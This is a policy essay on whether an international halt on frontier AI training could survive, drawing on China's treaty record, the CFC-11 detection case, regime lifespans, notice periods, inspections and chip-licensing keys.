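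Mao's death shows how much can change when a leader dies. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested four of Mao's closest allies, including his widow. By the end of 1978 Deng had become more powerful than Hua and begun to reverse Mao's economic policies. But the new leaders continued Mao's opening to the United States because it served their own plans, and the two countries established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. Whatever Xi had promised, a halt would be more likely to outlast him if his possible successors also thought that superintelligence threatened the party.

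### Four tests of China's word

The IAEA has never found China in breach of its nuclear safeguards agreement, but the agreement requires little, because China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection. China's record on nuclear exports is worse. In 1995, three years after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state-owned company sold about 5,000 magnets for uranium centrifuges to an uninspected laboratory in Pakistan. American officials accepted that China's leaders might not have known about the sale. In May 1996, China promised not to help uninspected nuclear facilities, and it issued rules on nuclear exports the next year.

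In February 2026, the United States made the more serious accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020. China denied it. The head of the international monitoring body said its network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear explosion. China has signed the treaty that bans such tests but has not ratified it, and the treaty is not in force.

China's record in trade disputes is better than its reputation. James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, reviewed complaints against China at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2018. They found that China had almost always moved towards opening its market after losing or settling a case. For example, it ended its export quotas and taxes on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, in 2015, a year after losing a case brought by the United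 States, the European Union and Japan.

After losing a WTO case, China sometimes changed little in practice. It lost a case about foreign payment-card companies in 2012 but did not license an American company to process domestic card payments until 2020. The WTO does not normally make a country pay for harm done before a ruling, so a government can break a rule for years, comply after it loses, and keep what it gained. A state that broke a halt on frontier AI and complied only after a ruling would likewise keep the models it had already trained.

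In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for domestic firms. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by 72 groups it thought were based in China had dropped from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline had begun about a year before the promises, and FireEye also credited Xi's military reforms and American criminal charges against Chinese officers.

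By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken the cyber pledge, and prosecutors had charged two hackers they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Relations were much worse by then, and a trade war was under way. The pledge had no inspectors, and it covered only theft for commercial advantage, so the two sides could disagree about the purpose of a break-in even if they agreed on who had done it.

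China's promise on Hong Kong is the closest case in length to a decades-long halt. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to leave the territory's social and economic systems and freedoms unchanged for fifty years from 1997. In 2020, less than halfway through that period, China imposed a national security law that the authorities have used to jail opposition politicians. Britain declared China in continuing breach of the treaty. China says that Hong Kong is an internal matter and that Britain has had no say there since the handover. The promise restricted the Communist Party's control of its own territory, and Britain could do little to enforce it.

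These cases suggest that China complies more readily when the rule is specific, others can verify compliance, and the Communist Party's power is not at stake. A cap on training runs could meet the first two conditions. Whether it threatened the party's power would depend on what Chinese leaders thought AI would do for them, and on whether they believed the United States had stopped too.

### How foreign instruments caught illegal CFC-11

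The most detailed example of how China behaves when its own companies break a treaty involves CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required China and other developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China reported that it had stopped.

CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly as old foam and refrigerators leaked less of it. The first sign of a problem was that this fall slowed by about half after 2012, according to air measurements at remote sites such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that global emissions had increased by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and concluded that somebody was probably producing the gas again, most likely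 in eastern Asia.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit based in London, then contacted Chinese foam makers and went to factories. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues estimated how much of the gas came from China. They combined models of how air moves with records from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where pollution jumps when the wind blows from the mainland. In May 2019 they reported that emissions from eastern China had grown from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017. This increase, most of it from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations covered too little of the world to trace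 the rest.

China's central government began to act before the second study came out. In 2018 it sent inspectors to more than a thousand companies, but said the illegal production they found was too small to explain the global figures. It then tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and expanded its own air monitoring. In March 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to ten months in prison in a case involving CFC-11.

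The same foreign instruments showed that the crackdown had worked. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, less than before the illegal production began. Global emissions had also returned to roughly their earlier level.

This looks like lax enforcement, not a covert violation by the state. Nobody has shown that national leaders knew about the production, and they had little to gain from protecting small foam companies. A forbidden AI project, however, could have a sponsor in the army or the Politburo, in which case the central government would be investigating itself.

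About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the first published evidence, and it took at least another year for most of the production to stop. The ozone layer could recover from that delay, but a hidden AI training program might have finished in that time. A data centre also does not release a telltale gas like the one measured at the station in South Korea.

Evidence that outsiders can collect and publish would also be valuable in a halt on AI. Scientists could show everyone their measurements, which China could not dismiss as American intelligence. Governments would be in a similar position if shared sensors at data centres produced records that both sides could read, rather than intelligence that one side had to keep secret.

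### A twenty-year moratorium in Chinese conditions

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. National regulators, independent of politicians, would license large models, shut down forbidden projects and, in extreme cases, break up the companies responsible. A 2025 critique written for a policy hackathon concluded that the plan would need substantial changes to work under China's political system.

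The first difficulty is independence, because a Chinese regulator answers to the party and faces pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. It might enforce the treaty at first, then overlook a training run that a company had under-reported, and later a bigger one. The critique cites Ant Group, a financial technology company whose huge share sale Chinese regulators stopped in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. The company's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized regulators in public. The case is an example of regulators following political priorities, but it also shows how quickly the state can stop a powerful company when China's leaders want to.

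Chinese regulators also tend to enforce rules in campaigns, cracking down on one problem until the party considers another more urgent. The critique quotes a 2025 report on AI safety in China that calls enforcement by the two main AI regulators "selective and uneven". The crackdown on CFC-11 suggests that a campaign can succeed against a known offender. A halt would also need inspectors to keep checking data centres in its fifteenth year, even when no scandal had drawn attention to them.

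According to the critique, local officials carry out much of national policy, but their careers depend heavily on growth and investment, so an official with a successful AI company in the province has good reason to shield it from inspectors. During China's campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. Most of the illegal CFC-11 came from in and around the same two provinces, in some of the same years. AI companies may be easier to watch than foam factories, since they are fewer and much better known, but the critique also cites provinces such as Anhui and Guizhou, which already support their own AI or cloud computing businesses.

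Finally, China's leaders might sincerely accept a halt and later change their minds. China still struggles to make the best chips in large numbers, so it has reason to keep a treaty that protects its access to foreign technology. As it becomes self-sufficient, a threat to cut off its chip supply becomes weaker. According to the critique, this kind of change in national interests is the biggest challenge for any ambitious AI treaty.

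Events in November 2026 partly support that argument. The United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought it was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Export controls may slow Chinese AI for now, but they also encourage China to make its own chips, which would later weaken a threat to withhold them. Under a halt, Chinese chip factories would also have to admit foreign inspectors, because otherwise nobody abroad could count the chips they made.

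A self-sufficient China could still have reasons to comply, since its leaders might fear losing control of a superintelligence or losing the race to an American one. The critique's argument is strongest if China joined mainly to get chips and trade.

The critique suggests several remedies. Treaty designers could stop insisting on independent regulators and ask instead for competent ones whose work outsiders can verify, as in China's civil nuclear industry. A treaty could offer equipment and training to local governments, which would put foreign experts close to local officials without accusing anyone of cheating. The central government and the party committees inside companies could take a larger part in enforcement. For the longer term, it recommends combining trade penalties with rewards for compliance, such as access to advanced chips, a leading role in shared research, and a share of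 the profits if some country eventually builds a safe and very valuable system.

Central control would help against a disobedient province, but the halt would have fewer defenders if the central government changed course. The critique acknowledges that more centralization brings risks. It also warns against deciding that China could never comply, since this might insult the people whose cooperation a treaty needs, and suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle. That view of the United States was reasonable in 2025, and a year later the American president was no more supportive of AI rules in public.

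### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026, and by July their officials were planning the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two governments' accounts of the May summit differed. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that they shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements confirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

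Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control and work together to prevent its misuse (Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). Afterwards both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The American version said that the next exchange would take place "by" November, and the Chinese version said "in" November. The American version also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on that term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese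 version used "AI".

The wording would matter far more for a halt than for a dialogue, because a ban on "super intelligence" could cover every AI system or only those far beyond human ability, depending on whose meaning applied. China's official list of results, in People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), did include a statement that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. So China can later endorse in writing something close to what only the Americans had claimed at first. The list did not mention North Korea's weapons.

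The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted by AsiaOne).

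The broader version of the agreement would cover a drone choosing a target, while the narrower one might cover only the order to start an attack. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that a week after the interview, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

A promise not to use autonomous weapons could have little effect, even if both sides meant it, depending on how they define the term. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, has reported that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. Almost no army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by promising not to use one.

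An earlier agreement was narrower and better recorded. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to a report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the White House published the agreement and an official Chinese summary included the same point, so anyone can now quote it to either government.

Bessent described the understanding in an interview, and no senator voted for it, so it commits a later American president to little. Trump must leave office in January 2029, and even before then he could say that Bessent had described the conversation wrongly. China's leaders know this, so they have little reason to change their own military plans in return.

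Xi may stay in power longer than Trump, and Chinese officials have strong reasons to follow his instructions, so his personal word could be worth more than Trump's for some years. But a promise that neither government has explained gives those officials little guidance, and nobody in China can criticize Xi for breaking it. At a White House press conference in September 2015, on the day of the cyber pledge, Xi also said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 American officials were reporting missiles there. China replied that it had the right to defend its own territory, and Xi's single sentence left plenty of room to argue about what he had promised.

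Recent trade deals between the two leaders are easier to check because compliance can be measured in tons and dollars, while the two governments have no comparable measure of whether a human was involved in a military decision. Bessent said in September that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on another $17 billion of farm goods, and US officials said that deliveries of rare earths were also falling short (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)). This is only the American account, and Washington announced its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

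The incident channel may be more useful than the military understanding. If American intelligence noticed an undeclared cluster of chips during a halt, officials could ask China about it privately before deciding that its government was cheating. China could then investigate a company or a province without first defending itself in public. This would require officials on both sides who had the authority to answer and had dealt with each other before. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce were expected to be among the main topics.

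## Treaty terms for governments that will change

The United States or China could come under a different kind of government during a twenty-year halt. A treaty designed only for the governments that sign it might then fail, so negotiators need terms that would still work after a coup, a revolution or a slow loss of democracy.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, also recorded when each autocratic regime they covered began and ended. They count a regime as over when there is a change in the basic rules about who can lead and who influences policy. A regime can therefore outlive its leader, and about half of the time it did.

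| Kind of autocracy | Median life | Chance of lasting 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Military or personalist | 8 years | 18% |
| All autocracies | 14 years | 37% |
| Party-based | Roughly 23 years | 55% |

The last column assumes that a regime is equally likely to collapse in every year, which is a simplification. The figure for party-based regimes is approximate. Their lifespans resembled those of unbroken periods of autocracy in another dataset, where the median period lasted 23 years.

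Personalist rulers and their regimes usually fall together, and more than 80% of these collapses involve force. More than half of all the collapses in the data led to another autocracy. After a violent change of regime, foreign inspectors might have to deal with officials who have never read the treaty and do not control all of the country's data centres.

China's Communist Party has governed for 77 years, longer than most party-based regimes last. But *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) found that party-led regimes don't last as long when one person accumulates power, and that the death of such a ruler is especially likely to cause a crisis. Xi Jinping's accumulation of power therefore makes the party's long survival a less reliable guide to its future.

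Democracies change too. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses the judgements of thousands of experts to score countries from 0 to 1 on an index of liberal democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and only 18 that were becoming more democratic. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th place to 51st out of 179 in 2025 alone. According to Verfassungsblog, V-Dem still considers the United States an electoral democracy, but no longer a liberal one.

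The steepest American decline was in Congress's ability to restrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. That ability is one of the main things that should make a democracy keep its promises. Expert scores are partly opinion, and the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms may restore some of what Congress lost. Still, a country's type of government when it signs a halt is weak evidence of how it will be governed fifteen years later. Leeds and Savun found that major institutional change makes alliances more likely to end early, which suggests that this uncertainty matters.

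### Two democratizations and a revolution

Argentina and Brazil had military governments in the 1970s, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each built uranium enrichment facilities without telling international inspectors and worried about what the other was doing. Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 and Brazil to civilian rule in 1985. The new presidents soon began visiting each other's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants.

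In 1991 Argentina and Brazil formally renounced nuclear weapons and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites alongside IAEA inspectors. The arrangement has lasted 35 years under presidents of the left and the right. It also survived a period of democratic decline in Brazil that Nord and colleagues say turned around with the 2022 election. They now count Argentina among the countries where democracy is declining.

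Democracy probably helped Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear weapons, since their civilian presidents wanted more control over the officers who had run secret nuclear programs. But the military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Both countries were also deep in debt, and neither was close to having a bomb. Renouncing the bomb was therefore fairly easy for them, but a halt on AI might be harder for a country near the frontier.

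Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, when it was a monarchy. The clerics who took power in the 1979 revolution ended the Shah's alliance with the United States but stayed in the treaty. At first the treaty barely constrained them, because they had stopped most of the Shah's nuclear projects. They restarted nuclear work in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for 18 years, and two years later the agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations.

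Iran has still not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found it in breach again in June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, while its foreign minister said it remained committed to the treaty (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025). In 2026, after American and Israeli strikes, a member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw (Flatoff, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, 2026). The IAEA's board voted in September to report Iran to the UN Security Council (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). By late November a senior legislator was promising to pass a withdrawal law quickly once Iran's leaders decided to leave (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026). An Iranian analyst told DW that people had often raised the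 idea of withdrawing, but it had never become government policy.

A treaty can outlive the regime that signed it, and a new regime can find it useful to remain a member while breaking the rules, as Iran did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil didn't join that treaty until the 1990s, but they have since kept their promises more reliably than Iran has. With only three countries, it is hard to separate the effect of democracy from the effect of being in a safer region.

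### Fixed terms and criteria for ending

A halt could last for a fixed term or continue until its members ended it. Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which members would set up an organization to propose conditions for raising the limit on training runs. If members had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

A short term makes signing easier, because a government can agree to five years without accepting that the halt may need to last for decades. But the halt can then end without any government withdrawing. A twenty-year halt made up of five-year terms would need three renewals, and if each had a 90% chance of success, there would be a 73% chance that all three succeed.

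Renewal can also depend on who happens to be in office when a treaty expires. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire sixteen days after Joe Biden became president in 2021. Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years with two days left. If the treaty had expired a month earlier, the decision would have been Donald Trump's, and his officials had not agreed on an extension with Russia.

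Finke points out two other drawbacks of a fixed term. Companies that expect the halt to expire can spend its last years preparing to resume, and opponents know when to lobby. Negotiators could reduce the risk by having the halt continue unless a member objects in writing. American senators who doubted the halt would probably resist automatic renewal. A long-serving autocrat might resist a short term, because their country would bear the early burden before an unknown American president decided whether to continue.

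Members also need to know what would count as success. Finke examined the termination rules of major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set criteria for ending the treaty as a whole, and most only explained how one member could leave. If a halt treaty had the same gap, a president who sincerely believed that scientists had solved alignment might have no agreed option except to withdraw. Other governments could easily mistake that for an attempt to win the AI race.

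Good criteria for ending a halt are hard to write, because companies would work towards the test itself. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the first result had been enough to end a halt, the halt would have ended too early.

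The members could instead ask a council of experts to judge whether the danger had passed. Finke warns that governments might see this as a loss of sovereignty, since they could disagree with the experts about which risks matter most. An autocracy would probably object to any expert it could not choose or dismiss. In a democracy, a newly elected government might object that foreign scientists were overruling the voters.

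### Notice periods and breakout time

Finke recommends a four-month notice period, compared with twelve months in MIRI's draft treaty. Four months would be short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

Finke considers a country outside the halt that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Under the shorter notice period, members who gave notice as soon as the work began would be free to resume when it finished. Under a twelve-month period, they would have to wait another eight months. Members who took three months to detect the construction would be late even under the shorter period.

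Another danger is that a member leaves to get ahead, in which case the others would want as much warning as possible. Suppose the departing state needs six months to build a data centre and four months to train a forbidden system, so its breakout time is ten months. The table shows how many months would pass between the announcement of its withdrawal and the completion of the system.

| Rule for the departing state | 4 months' notice | 12 months' notice |
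|---|---|---|
| It may build during the notice period | 10 | 16 |
| It may not build until the notice period ends | 14 | 22 |
| It must also give up its chips, and needs 8 months to replace them | 22 | 30 |
| It ignores the notice period | 10 | 10 |

If a departing state can legally build a data centre during a four-month notice period, the other members get no more warning than they would with no notice period, because the data centre takes longer than four months to build. Requiring the state to give up its chips adds as much time in this example as lengthening the notice period from four months to twelve. Both rules work only if the departing state obeys them, which is more likely if inspectors already have access to its data centres.

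A government can use a treaty's notice period to prepare for leaving, as Japan did with the Washington Naval Treaty. When Japan signed the treaty in 1922, party politicians led its government. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and required two years' notice. In 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, and no party politician led the country again until after the Second World War. The government gave notice in December 1934. By the time the treaty expired at the end of 1936, Japanese designers had spent two years planning the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

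The two dangers call for different rules. Negotiators could require any member that leaves alone to give long notice and surrender its chips, but let the members vote quickly to raise the limit together if an outsider began to catch up. However, a member that had discovered a real threat might not be able to convince the others in time. The United States would probably resist giving up its chips more than most countries, since its companies own so many. A personalist ruler who valued the freedom to change policy suddenly would resist both rules.

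Finke would go further and leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable country remained outside the halt. International law generally lets a state leave a treaty without such a clause only if the other members consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Omitting the clause could prevent some open withdrawals, but Finke acknowledges that a state with no acceptable way to leave is more likely to cheat. A closed state has a better chance of hiding violations than a democracy does, so the rule might keep the United States from withdrawing openly but lead China to violate the halt in secret.

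### Binding the next government

Governments that expect to lose power may sign treaties to bind their successors, as Gartzke and Gleditsch argued. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, examined when governments choose stricter terms for this purpose, using alliances between 1945 and 2003. A defence pact commits later leaders to close military cooperation, while a promise to consult leaves them more discretion. Mattes expected a government to prefer a defence pact if its likely successors felt differently about the alliance, if it thought it would soon lose office, and if the drawbacks of binding itself were not too great. The evidence supported all three expectations.

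An invented example shows how these conditions would work in a halt. Suppose strict terms take away flexibility worth 2 points to the governing party, but save a halt worth 6 points to it if an opposition hostile to the halt wins the next election. If the party has a 50% chance of losing, it expects to gain 3 points from strict terms, which is more than the 2 it gives up, so it would prefer them. If it has a 20% chance of losing, it expects to gain only 1.2 points and would prefer looser terms. If the opposition also supports the halt, the party gains nothing from strict terms because the halt would survive without them.

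Foreign negotiators might therefore get the strictest terms from a government that is about to lose power to the halt's opponents. Those opponents would also have the strongest motive to escape the terms. Strict wording would do little to stop them, as past American withdrawals suggest. A treaty would slow them down more if it required steps that take a long time to reverse, such as moving chips to sites under foreign monitoring, closing large clusters, or writing the limits into domestic law.

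However, a mistake would also take a long time to reverse. If, in the third year, experts found a safe way to develop AI, a country that had given up its clusters would be slow to benefit. Opposition parties in democracies would resist such terms most, and in the United States the opposition party usually has enough senators to block a treaty. Autocrats who expect no hostile successor would resist too, because the terms would mostly restrain the autocrats themselves.

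A treaty can also say what happens if a member breaks up. The Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in July 1991 and ceased to exist five months later. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in 1992 to take over its obligations, and by the end of 1996 the last three had sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia. A halt treaty could likewise make every successor state responsible for the chips on its territory. New states might resist giving up chips, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 after promising in 1994 to respect its borders.

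### Inspectors who do not need local help

In a closed country, journalists, judges and legislators are unlikely to reveal a covert violation, so the treaty has to give that job to outsiders. One possible model is ABACC, the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The inspectors come from the country with the most to lose if the other cheats, and both countries accept the same intrusion. Under a halt, China and the United States could station engineers permanently at each other's data centres, where they could read sensors directly instead of relying on reports from a national regulator.

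Foreign inspectors would also help with lax enforcement. A president who disliked the halt could appoint a passive regulator, but the inspectors would still see a forbidden training run. If all members paid into a common inspection budget, no government could weaken the inspections just by cutting its own agency's staff. A member could still refuse to pay its share, so the budget would need reserves.

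The main drawback of inspections is the loss of secrets. Inspectors at a data centre might learn about military work or a company's methods, and only inspectors from a rival country would be worth having. Autocracies would probably resist most, because foreigners who can move around and talk to staff may discover much more than violations of the halt. But democracies resist too. In 2004 Brazil, a democracy with a long record of accepting inspections, hid parts of its new centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect its technology. The two sides agreed to give inspectors a partial view of the centrifuges.

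Inspectors also need the host government to let them in. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, noted in April that the location of more than 400 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unknown. It saw no prospect of full inspections until Iran and the United States agreed to end the war, and it warned that inspectors might permanently lose track of the material. In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

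Under a halt, inspectors' loss of access to a data centre could be more urgent, because a forbidden training run might finish within weeks. The treaty could treat refusing access as a violation after a few days, whatever the reason. That would be hard on a government that closed a site because of a real emergency. It would also let a hostile neighbour cause a crisis by threatening an attack that forced the inspectors to leave.

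### Keys to each other's chips

Finke mentions proposals for members of a halt to hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any one member could then stop prohibited work by withholding its key. In one possible design, large clusters would need a new licence every month, signed by both the United States and China. If inspectors lost access to a Chinese data centre, the United States could refuse to sign, and the chips there would stop working when the licence ran out.

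Such keys would help against all three kinds of failure. A state that withdrew, or that inspectors caught cheating, would lose the use of its licensed chips. A company that its government was not watching closely would still need a foreign signature. Finke's recommendations assume that governments will not have this technology. Without it, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

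The keys could not protect a halt in its first years, because most existing chips were not built to need them and engineers would have to make the locks resistant to governments with plenty of time and skill. Over several decades new chips would replace the old ones, so the keys would be more useful in a long halt than in a five-year pause. Chips that a government had hidden before the change would still work without a key.

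A larger risk is that a member could withhold its key for reasons unrelated to the halt. If each of two members had a 1% chance per year of doing so in a dispute over something like trade or Taiwan, the chance of at least one shutdown in twenty years would be 33%. If hospitals and banks relied on the same chips, the damage could be severe enough to end the halt. A lock that blocked only very large training runs would be safer but harder to design.

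American companies would probably challenge the keys in court, and a presidential candidate could easily campaign against letting Beijing switch off American data centres. A personalist ruler might object even more strongly, because the chips that run the regime's surveillance could stop working in the middle of an uprising. If the uprising succeeded, the same dependence would help maintain a halt, because the new rulers would inherit the data centres but need foreign signatures to keep them running.
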